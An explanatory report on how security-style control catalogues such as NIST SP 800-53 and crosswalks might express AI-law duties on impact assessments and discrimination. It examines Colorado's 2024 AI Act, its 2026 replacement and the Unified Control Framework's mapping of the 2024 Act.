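# Can security-style control catalogues express AI duties about impact and discrimination?

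## Control catalogues, crosswalks and duties about results

In information security, a control is a safeguard or practice that an organisation must have in place, described so that an assessor can check it. A control catalogue is a structured list of controls, and organisations select the ones their systems need. The standard American example is Special Publication 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards for the rest of the government. Federal agencies must use it, and other organisations may choose to. Organisations that use such catalogues routinely put a control in place once, then show the same evidence to several auditors.

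Some AI laws now require organisations to study how a system may affect people and to protect those people from discriminatory results. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included both duties, but the legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower law. Whether security control catalogues can express such duties depends a good deal on the details of how a control works.

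### One control, from wording to verdict

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current revision of SP 800-53, groups its controls into families such as access control, incident response and risk assessment. AC-7, in the access control family, deals with failed logins and is meant to stop an attacker from guessing passwords until one works.

Under part (a) of AC-7, the organisation enforces a limit on how many times in a row a user may fail to log in within a given period. Under part (b), the system reacts automatically when someone exceeds the limit. The organisation picks one or more reactions from a list: lock the account for a while, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next login prompt, alert the administrator, or take some other action of its choosing. AC-7 does not fix the number of attempts or the length of any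 period. These are parameters, values that a control leaves open for the organisation or its regulator to set.

A discussion follows the control and explains the trade-offs. For example, lockouts are usually temporary because an attacker could otherwise shut out real users by typing wrong passwords on their accounts. The "enhancements" come after the discussion and are optional additions, such as wiping a phone after too many failed logins.

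NIST publishes assessment procedures in a companion volume, SP 800-53A. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts them for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive federal data. Its procedure for failed logins derives directly from the one for AC-7. It breaks the requirement into short statements that the assessor finds true or not: the organisation has defined the number of attempts and the period; it has chosen a reaction and, if that is a timed lock, a duration; the system enforces the limit; and the chosen reaction follows when a user exceeds it.

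The assessor can gather evidence in three ways. They can examine the access policy, configuration settings, audit records and system security plan. They can interview administrators, developers and security staff. They can also test the mechanism under specified conditions and compare the result with the expected behavior, in this case by entering wrong passwords and checking whether the account locks. Ross and Pillitteri prescribe no minimum number of methods or documents. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the latter also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide.

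Under this procedure, an assessor mostly checks whether the organisation has chosen a value, and never whether the value is a good one. An organisation that set its limit at 500 attempts and enforced it would meet the wording. In practice, an outside body often prevents this by setting the value itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found four agencies doing so for the states with which they share data. The values below come from GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020) and reflect the rules at that time.

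| Agency | Data it shares with states | Failed logins allowed before lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Health coverage information | 3 within 15 minutes |
| FBI, Criminal Justice Information Services | Criminal justice information | No more than 5 |
| Internal Revenue Service | Federal tax information | No more than 3 within 120 minutes |
| Social Security Administration | Personal information for state programmes | No fewer than 3 and no more than 5 |

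GAO classed these as conflicting parameters, but a state could probably meet all four by locking accounts after three failures within 120 minutes. Any three failures within 15 minutes are also within 120, so the longer window catches everything the shorter one would, though the Medicare agency would have to accept the stricter rule. Organisations can often reconcile thresholds on a single scale by adopting the strictest. But a state that went further and locked accounts after two failures would breach the Social Security Administration's minimum.

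### Baselines, crosswalks and the hub

No organisation puts every control in place. A baseline is a ready-made selection for systems of a given sensitivity, and NIST publishes its baselines in a separate volume, SP 800-53B. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) shows a baseline in use. The department rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would do. AC-7 applies at all three levels. The control for locking idle devices applies only to moderate and high systems, and the limit on simultaneous sessions applies only to high ones. Parameters can also be stricter at higher ratings. For example, the department disables an unused account after 90 days on a moderate system and after 30 on a high one.

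A crosswalk is a table that links the requirements of one document to those of another. Open Security Architecture, a community website, links AC-7 to entries in the international security standard ISO 27001, the payment card industry's security standard and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, among others. A reader who has dealt with failed logins under one of these documents can find the corresponding passage in the others.

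*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) lists the questions that people use crosswalks to answer. Two of them explain most of the commercial interest. The first is how far conforming to one standard helps an organisation conform to another, and what it leaves out. The second is which requirements, across all of an organisation's obligations, a particular assessment will validate. The paper points out that many existing crosswalks cannot be used to answer either question because they record that two requirements are related but not how. The requirements might be equivalent, they might overlap, or one might be a precondition for the other. A crosswalk that does not specify this is a "bare" crosswalk, and labelling each link with a relationship type would fix the problem.

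A hub catalogue is one catalogue to which many laws and standards are linked. Linking ten documents pair by pair takes 45 crosswalks, while linking each to a hub takes ten, and an eleventh document adds one more instead of ten. A hub saves more work on compliance than on crosswalks. The state in the GAO example configures its lockout once, keeps one set of records and shows them to the health, police, tax and benefits auditors in turn. NIST presents its wider risk management framework as a basis for agencies to accept one another's assessment evidence. It also plans to use the gaps that mappings expose to improve the catalogue, and in August 2025 it issued a minor release with new controls and enhancements. A hub can therefore grow when a new law requires something it lacks.

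The U.S. Department of Education already works in roughly this way. Its access standard combines its own baseline with controls from the federal cloud security programme and the tax authority's rules, so that the whole department uses one consistent set of parameters. However, all of those sources are about protecting systems and data, and most of them already use the terms of SP 800-53.

### Configurations, processes and results

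Legal and regulatory duties differ in what a person has to look at to tell whether someone has met them.

A prescribed configuration fixes a setting. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-7 Unsuccessful Login Attempts* sets the values the control leaves blank at ten failed attempts in ten minutes and a lockout of at least 15 minutes. An assessor can read the setting from the system and test it in a few minutes, and two competent assessors should reach the same finding. Some security controls are less precise. AC-6, on "least privilege", limits users to the access they need for their assigned tasks, and somebody has to judge what they need.

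A process duty requires an activity. For example, the Department of Education must review user accounts every month on its high-impact systems and every quarter on the rest. The assessor looks for dated records and talks to the reviewers. Records are good evidence that a review took place, but weaker evidence that the reviewers thought carefully.

The impact assessment is the most important process duty for AI law. It is a documented study, made before or during a system's use, of how the system may affect people. It typically describes what the system is for, who may be harmed and how, and what the organisation plans to do about it. American federal agencies have written a similar document, the environmental impact statement, since the 1970s, and SP 800-53 itself contains a control that calls for privacy impact assessments. An impact assessment is meant to inform a decision, so its findings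 should be able to change what the organisation does.

Whether a results duty is met depends on how people are affected. Protection from discrimination is the main example, and American law recognises two forms of it that need to be kept separate.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion, so it depends on the reason for the decision. An employer commits it by rejecting a candidate because she is a woman, or by deliberately having software score women lower.

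Disparate impact requires no such motive and arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The classic US Supreme Court case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent. Even when a requirement produces a gap between groups, an employer who can show that it is necessary for the job may still have a defence.

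A statute can also combine a duty about results with a standard of conduct. Colorado's 2024 Act required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, so assessing compliance involves looking at both what happened to those people and what a careful company would have done.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

People in security have worked with outcomes for years, but they use the word to mean something else.

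The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to organise their security programmes, consists largely of statements it calls outcomes. Open Security Architecture links AC-7 to the outcome that users, services and hardware are authenticated, which describes a state of the organisation's own safeguards. The assessment literature uses the word in the same way. When NIST (2022) announced the present edition of SP 800-53A, it described the procedures as a way to verify that controls achieve "the desired security and privacy outcomes". GAO likewise describes the assessment step as a check that controls produce the desired outcomes "with respect to satisfying the security and privacy requirements", so the outcomes are measured against the requirements.

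In discrimination law, an outcome is what happens to people, such as whether they get the job, the loan or the flat. The organisation's safeguards are separate from that outcome, though they may explain it or help to excuse it.

AC-7 shows how a limit applied equally to everyone can affect groups unequally. One of its enhancements limits failed attempts at biometric login, by fingerprint or face. NIST notes that biometrics are probabilistic, that many factors affect whether a person can authenticate, and that organisations should choose the number of attempts based on factors they define themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fingerprint reader wrongly rejects 2% of attempts by younger employees and 10% of attempts by older ones, whose prints can be harder to read, and that the system locks an account after three failures. If attempts were independent, the chance of three wrongful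 rejections in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million, for a younger employee and 0.1³, or 1,000 in a million, for an older one. A fivefold gap in error rates would thus produce a 125-fold gap in lockouts. Real failures tend to cluster, since a worn fingertip stays worn, and this would narrow the gap without closing it.

An assessor who examined the settings, interviewed the administrator and tested the lock would correctly return a finding of "satisfied", because the organisation defined a limit and the system enforces it. The outcome is good in the security sense. The procedure does not cover the outcome in the other sense, which includes whether older staff are losing working time, whether their employer has a sufficient reason for using this reader, and whether another login method would serve as well. An organisation could consider equal access when it sets the limit, but the control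 does not require it to.

### The question and three answers

Views differ on whether catalogues and crosswalks can express AI laws that require impact assessments and protection from discriminatory results. One view is that such duties can go into a single hub catalogue alongside the security controls, with crosswalks to each law. Another is that impacts and discrimination cannot be catalogued, because the legal questions about them are lost when translated into controls. A third, intermediate proposal would put the process duties in the catalogue and leave the judgement of results outside it.

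## What Colorado's 2024 law required and what replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms on which they got them.

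The Act divided its duties between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the bank is the deployer and the firm that built the model is the developer. Most of the duties relevant to this report fell on deployers.

### Algorithmic discrimination and reasonable care

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of age, disability, race, religion, sex, limited proficiency in English or another protected characteristic. The phrase covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The definition excluded a company's own testing for bias, and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

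The word "unlawful" makes this definition hard to turn into a control. Suppose a hiring tool advances 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. An assessor could establish those figures quickly, but whether they amount to algorithmic discrimination depends on whether the employer can justify the tool, and the Act contained no test for that. The assessor would have to apply state and federal discrimination law and reach a conclusion that a court might not share. Every duty that uses the term "algorithmic discrimination" requires the same legal judgment.

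The law's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This set a standard for conduct rather than results. A lender that tested its model thoroughly and monitored it in use could have met the duty even if an unforeseeable fault led the model to reject qualified applicants unlawfully. Those applicants could still have sued under discrimination law. A lender that did no testing could have breached the duty even if its model happened to treat everyone fairly.

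### The duties to do and document things

The Act supplemented this central duty with more concrete ones. Some would fit in a control catalogue with little change, and others depend on the definition.

Deployers needed a risk-management policy and programme that set out the principles, processes and staff they used to identify, document and mitigate risks of algorithmic discrimination. They had to review it regularly, and it had to be reasonable given their size, their systems, their data and the guidance in a recognised framework. The Act named the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001. The first is a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, and the second is an international standard, open to certification, for how an organisation manages its AI. An assessor can easily confirm that a programme exists and that people run it, but has to use judgement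 to decide whether it is reasonable for a company of that size, much as with "least privilege" in security.

Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or one for a comparable set of systems. To the extent that the deployer reasonably knew the information, it had to include:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits;
- an analysis of whether using it posed known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them;
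- the categories of data that went in, and the outputs that came out;
- an overview of any data the deployer used to customise the system;
- the metrics for its performance and its known limitations;
- any transparency measures, such as telling consumers that the system was in use;
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

Most of these items are descriptions that an assessor could check off against the document. The exception is the analysis of discrimination risk, which a deployer cannot complete properly without some view of what would be unlawful. An assessor who confirmed only that the document had a heading for this analysis would learn very little.

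The timing of assessments raised the same difficulty. Deployers had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, which is as easy to check as a password rule. But they also had to complete a new one within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available. The Act defined that as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Someone therefore had to make a legal judgment about whether a software update created such a risk to know whether the 90 days had started. An assessment after such a modification also had to state how far the deployer's use had matched the developer's intended use.

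Deployers also had to review each system every year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. This was the process duty that came closest to a duty about results, but as worded, it required deployers to carry out the review, and the absence of discrimination was the review's purpose.

The duties towards individual consumers were easier to express as controls. Before a decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and how to contact the deployer. If the decision was adverse, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including how the system contributed and what data it processed. It also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. An assessor could sample a hundred rejected applicants and count how many received the required statement.

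Reporting was harder because, in effect, a deployer had to conclude that its own system had produced an unlawful result before it had anything to report. Once it discovered that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the Attorney General, who could take it to court. Developers had a wider duty, which also covered credible reports from deployers and discrimination that the developers' testing showed was "reasonably likely" to have occurred. They had to notify both the Attorney General and the deployers they knew of. They also had to give deployers the documentation needed for their assessments, including how the developer had evaluated the system for discrimination.

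Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met several other conditions. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices and make reports.

If a deployer had completed an impact assessment under another law, that assessment satisfied the Colorado requirement as long as it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". This provision anticipated the idea behind a hub catalogue by writing a crosswalk link into statute, with a loose relationship type. The Act left open who would decide whether two assessments were similar enough, and how.

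### The presumption and the defence

The Act gave a deployer or developer a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care if it complied with its section of the Act and any rules the Attorney General made. In an enforcement action, the state would then have had to show that the company had not used reasonable care despite complying. Read literally, this condition is circular, because each section includes the duty of reasonable care itself. The presumption makes sense only if the condition refers to the more concrete duties, such as the programme, assessments and notices required of a deployer.

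Under the Act, a company that could prove it had carried out its process duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The Attorney General could still rebut that presumption with evidence that, for example, the company's own assessment described a serious risk and nobody acted on it.

The Act also offered an affirmative defence, which the company had to prove. The company must have discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review. It must also have otherwise complied with both the latest version of the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as demanding as the Act, or with any framework the Attorney General designated. Requiring both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 was stricter than the rule for the risk programme, which accepted either one. Compliance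 with the NIST framework was also awkward to prove, because the framework is voluntary guidance and there is no official assessment of whether an organisation complies with it.

Rules that give a presumption or defence to those who follow a named framework are called safe harbours, and other states have them too. Colorado's gave companies a reason to link the Act to frameworks they already used, and the governance-software company Credo AI published a mapping of the Act. But both protections applied only when the Attorney General brought a case under the Act. The Act gave individuals no right to sue, and if a rejected applicant had sued under ordinary discrimination law, the company could not have relied on either protection.

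### The 2026 Act

The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

The legislature voted for the repeal before the 2024 duties were due to begin, but the repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, together with the new text. On a literal reading, the old duties have been in effect since 30 June and will remain so until the end of the year. They have had no practical force, because only the Attorney General can enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reported that he had confirmed he would not do so over the summer. A court order, described below, also bars him from enforcing them.

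The new Act applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act covers decisions in much the same areas of life as the 2024 law, except legal services, and drops that law's definition of algorithmic discrimination.

| Duty in the 2024 Act | Kind of duty | In the 2026 Act |
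|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Standard of conduct, aimed at a result | Dropped; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Process, with a test of reasonableness | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Process, with a legal judgement inside it | Dropped |
| Annual review for discrimination | Process, with a legal judgement inside it | Dropped |
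| Report of discovered discrimination | Process, triggered by a legal judgement | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Process | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Process | Replaced by an explanation of the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of data and appeal | Process | Kept on request; human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Process | Kept in shorter form |

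The legislature removed the duties that required a company to judge whether its own system discriminated unlawfully, and largely kept those that an assessor can check from records. It also changed the definition of a substantial modification, which now depends on whether a system's intended, documented or marketed use has materially changed. A reader can establish this from the product documentation.

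Deployers must keep records showing compliance for at least three years after each decision. The explanation they send after an adverse outcome must describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell people how to ask for more information and exercise their rights. A consumer can have factually wrong data corrected, but not an opinion, a prediction or a score.

Of the remaining duties, human review takes the most judgement to assess. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output, and must consider the available primary evidence. An assessor can verify most of that from job descriptions and training logs. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output", which is harder to verify. If a log shows that a reviewer upheld 98% of the system's decisions, the system might be good, or the reviewer might not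 be checking the decisions properly.

Under the 2026 Act, developers and deployers can still be liable under state anti-discrimination law for decisions that their technology influenced, and courts must divide fault between them according to each one's part in the violation. A contract that shifts a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party is generally void. Complying with the Act is not a defence to a claim under any other law. The 2026 Act also drops the 2024 Act's presumption that a company with complete paperwork had been careful.

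Only the Attorney General enforces the new duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the extra work would need four-tenths of a full-time employee.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The Act requires the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after adverse outcomes, correction and human review. According to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, issued a revised interim draft on 6 October, and took written comments until 26 October, the day of the public hearing. The office does not appear to have published final rules by early December.

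In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that obligations under the rules should start no earlier than twelve months after the final version appears. The Attorney General's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that the statement is not binding and does not define those words. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules.

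The statutory duties should begin on 1 January even if the Attorney General has not finished the rules by then, because the Act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. The law firm Davis Polk, however, described the January start as conditional on the rules being finished in time.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to stop the 2024 Act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported that the case also raises developers' free-speech rights.

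Three days later, at the parties' joint request, Magistrate Judge Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, suspended the case and barred the Attorney General from enforcing the 2024 Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, and from opening investigations under either. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the Attorney General adopts final rules. If the Attorney General adopted them on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January 2027, and the court would rule after that. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October.

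The 2026 Act's duties will therefore probably be unenforceable at first. As the order is worded, the Attorney General could not later pursue violations from that period. It is also unclear how much of the lawsuit will survive. The new Act omits the definition and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department challenged, and the order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

### Reasons for the repeal

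Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin, an employment-law blog. In his letter to the legislature, he objected, among other things, that the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct. That description of the law is disputable, since the Supreme Court held unintended effects unlawful in *Griggs* in 1971. But his objection shows that the part of the Act least like a security control was controversial from the start.

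Technology companies complained mainly about the cost and the effect on innovation, according to StateScoop, a news site on state government. Polis supported the postponement and set up a working group, which produced a new policy framework in March 2026. One dispute was over who should be liable when a system discriminates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the text Polis released would have made developers liable when customers used a tool as designed and deployers liable when they altered or misused it. The 2026 Act divides fault in a similar way.

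Some of the old Act's supporters also backed its repeal. Senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both the 2024 Act and the bill that replaced it, and Representatives Titone, Rutinel and Duran put their names to both. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad bipartisan support for the new bill. Legislators who wanted some protection for consumers may have preferred a narrower law to one facing a federal lawsuit, a reluctant governor and perhaps another delay.

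The main argument against the repeal is that it gives up prevention. An impact assessment should find a problem before or during a system's use, across everyone the system affects. An explanation goes to one person after a rejection, and that person usually cannot see that the system rejects women or older people more often. Discrimination law still covers that pattern, but someone has to find it first, and the 2026 Act does not require any company to look for it.

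Federal pressure has continued despite the repeal. In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Laws that still require assessments

Companies that operate in Colorado may still have to write assessments, because other laws require them.

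| Law | When it requires an assessment | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Automated technology that makes significant decisions about consumers, among other uses of personal data | New activities since 1 January 2026; older ones that continue, by 31 December 2027 |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Profiling with a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, among other uses of personal data | Since 1 July 2023 |
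| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Processing of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people's rights | Since 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain high-risk systems, mainly in public services, credit and insurance | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

California calls its document a risk assessment. Businesses must update it at least every three years, and sooner after a material change. Their first submissions to the state's privacy agency are due by 1 April 2028. The assessment focuses on privacy, although the regulations list unlawful discrimination among the harms a business may consider.

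California's rules on notices, opt-outs and access to information about automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's 2026 Act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds that the two have quite different thresholds. California's rules cover only businesses above a certain size or level of data use, and only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also covers tools that assist a decision, if their output matters to it. A ranking tool whose scores a trained recruiter properly reviews before deciding could therefore fall under Colorado's Act but outside California's rules.

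The Colorado Privacy Act still requires a data protection assessment for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact", so applying this duty involves a legal judgment. But it does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants, which leaves out hiring, one of the main uses that the 2024 Act was meant to reach.

The EU's version is the fundamental-rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. Where a data protection assessment already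 covers some of these points, the new assessment only has to complement it. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the later start date.

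## The case for a single catalogue

A company that uses AI to make decisions about people in Colorado, California and the EU may have to write several assessments, send several kinds of notice and keep records for several regulators. Supporters of a single catalogue think much of this work is repetition. They argue that AI laws address similar concerns in different words, and that most of the duties are activities, such as testing, documenting and monitoring a system and telling people about it. A control describes an activity, so one control can serve several laws. Where the laws differ on a deadline or a required calculation, the company can record the difference as a setting in the control.

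Colorado's legislature partly accepted this reasoning. Its 2024 Act let companies reuse similar impact assessments and treated a bank as fully compliant if its regulator examined it under AI rules at least as strict as the Act's. Those rules also had to address discrimination, by requiring regular audits against discrimination law and the mitigation of any algorithmic discrimination.

### The Unified Control Framework

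Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *The Unified Control Framework*. All three worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so has a commercial interest in the approach. Their framework links lists of risks, legal requirements and controls.

The first list has 50 risk scenarios, drawn largely from collections by MIT, NIST and IBM. Each describes a way an AI system could cause harm or create problems for an organisation. One is "disparate model performance", meaning unjustified or harmful differences in accuracy or outcomes between demographic groups. Others include model theft and dependence on a single vendor.

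The controls began as a list of more than 100, with at least one for each risk. Many overlapped, because documentation, testing and monitoring each help with several risks, and merging them left 41. Each of these addresses about four scenarios on average. A test against Colorado's law, described below, led to a 42nd.

Some of the controls would look familiar to a security assessor. The control on access to AI systems calls for defined roles, authentication, logging and regular reviews, and lists the configuration files and logs that would serve as evidence. Others are much broader, such as the one for keeping an AI system aligned with human values. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes compressed a large programme of work into one control.

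The framework handles differences between laws through a "configuration", which is the set of tasks an organisation must complete to satisfy a control for a particular system under particular laws. The tasks should be concrete enough to audit, and the completed tasks serve as evidence that the control is in place.

The paper's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The framework links the law to a general control on fairness testing, under which an organisation prepares test data, chooses metrics and compares the system's performance across demographic groups. The law also requires a disparate-impact calculation, so the configuration for a New York employer includes that calculation as a task. An employer elsewhere could use the same control without that task.

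A configuration can therefore hold much more than a parameter in a security catalogue. The failed-login control, AC-7, has a blank for a number, while a configuration can add whole tasks, so it can cover almost any activity a law requires. As a result, much of the legal work happens outside the 42 controls. Eisenberg and colleagues leave the organisation to choose the right configuration, and say that a system for deriving one precisely is beyond the paper's scope.

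They also argue that a shared set of controls protects a company's investment when laws change. Colorado's repeal of its 2024 Act partly tests this claim. A company that had prepared to give notices, correct data and hear appeals under that Act could keep those controls for the 2026 Act and change the settings, for example by adding the 30-day limit for explanations. Its impact assessments will have no use under the new Act, but it might reuse parts of them for California's regulations or Colorado's privacy law.

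### The test on Colorado's 2024 Act

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the framework by translating the 2024 Act into short requirements and linking each one to controls by hand. They report that the existing controls covered 13 of 14 requirements. The exception was the deployer's duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination it discovers. The library had controls for privacy breaches and harmful content but none for incidents in general, so the researchers added one.

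These figures do not match the rest of the paper. The methods section and the appendix both give twelve requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers. Two of the twelve are the same duty, to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, which the appendix lists once for each kind of company. On the appendix's count, the result would have been 11 of 12. One requirement lacks a control under either count, but the paper does not explain why its reported figures leave out two requirements.

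A supporter could still count the test as a success. It exposed a gap, one new control filled it, and that control is now available for any other law that requires incident reports.

Readers can also check the appendix against the statute. The table below covers the duties on deployers, and its last column compares each control's wording with what the Act required.

| Duty in the 2024 Act | Linked control | How well the control fits |
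|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None | The appendix has no row for this duty |
| Risk-management programme | Risk management, performance testing and fairness testing | Well, though someone must still judge whether the programme is reasonable |
| Impact assessment | Societal impact assessment | Poorly; the control is mainly about other kinds of impact |
| Annual review for discrimination | Fairness monitoring and remediation | Well for finding disparities, but not for deciding whether they are unlawful |
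| Notice before a decision | Disclosure of AI use | Well, once the configuration lists the required contents |
| Reasons, correction and appeal | User rights and recourse | Well, though the appendix's row mentions only the appeal |
| Public statement about systems in use | Sharing of documentation | Partly; the control concerns regulators and other third parties |
| Report of discovered discrimination | General incident response | Well, once someone has concluded that discrimination occurred |
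| Telling consumers that they are interacting with AI | Disclosure of AI use | Well |

The appendix omits the Act's central duty, the duty of reasonable care. This duty opens the Act's sections on developers and deployers, but the appendix starts with the second subsection of each. Eisenberg and colleagues do not explain the omission. A company that relied on the appendix to learn what the Act requires would see a control beside every entry and could conclude that the controls cover every requirement.

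The link for the impact assessment has a different problem. The control calls for a study of effects on employment, economic systems, power dynamics and cultural value, with stakeholder consultation. The Act's assessment covered the particular system and its risk of algorithmic discrimination, and did not require consultation. A bank could write a thoughtful study of how automated lending affects jobs and local economies without examining whether its own model wrongly rejects older applicants.

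Eisenberg and colleagues would put the statute's list of contents into the configuration. That could produce a compliant assessment, but nearly all of its content would come from the configuration rather than the control. It would be better to link the duty to several controls already in the library, including those on documentation, fairness testing and monitoring. This mistake is therefore easy to correct and is weak evidence against catalogues in general.

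The appendix also leaves out some duties that would suit a catalogue well. Deployers had to keep their impact assessments and related records for at least three years after a system's final deployment. The Attorney General could require them to hand over those records, or their risk policy, within 90 days.

### What the authors do not claim

The framework does not measure how far a control reduces a risk. Linking fairness testing to disparate performance assumes that testing helps by more than a negligible amount, but a company cannot use the framework to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Eisenberg and colleagues call this a critical limitation and suggest that incident databases might eventually supply the evidence.

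No independent party has assessed whether a company that follows the mapping complies with the law. The authors say that using the framework does not guarantee compliance and that outside evaluation remains critical. Their own checks relied mainly on interviews with colleagues. They also say that their basic assumption, that such a control framework can meaningfully reduce AI risk, "warrants scrutiny".

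*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes the Unified Control Framework as the most operationally mature work of its kind and proposes a complementary method for checking who actually holds authority over a decision. The paper objects that a company can link a control to the right law without anyone carrying the control out. The same could happen with AC-7, which is why NIST publishes assessment procedures alongside its catalogue. Similar procedures for AI controls would address the objection, so it does not count against having a catalogue.

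### Rules for merging obligations

A single catalogue also needs a way to decide when two duties are similar enough to share a control. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) sets out explicit rules for this for AI in transport systems, such as pedestrian detection at road junctions. It extracts 154 obligations from the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and merges them into 12 controls.

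They compare obligations using three tests:

- **Intent.** Do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register? If not, they stay separate.
- **Evidence.** Would one document satisfy an assessor checking either obligation? If not, they can share a control but need separate evidence.
- **Strictness.** Does meeting one obligation always mean meeting the other? If so, the control adopts the stricter one. If neither is stricter, the control includes both.

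Data governance illustrates how the rules apply. Checking that training data are complete and checking them for unfair bias both concern the dataset, but they are different actions, so the catalogue has a control for each. The EU AI Act also permits the processing of sensitive personal data to detect bias, under certain conditions. The other two documents have nothing comparable, so the catalogue lists this as an "extension", attached to the nearest control but not merged into it. The catalogue omits eight EU obligations because they concern outside bodies or official procedures, such as market surveillance and CE marking.

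The extensions let a single catalogue preserve differences between laws, so a company can do the shared work once and still see what is specific to each law.

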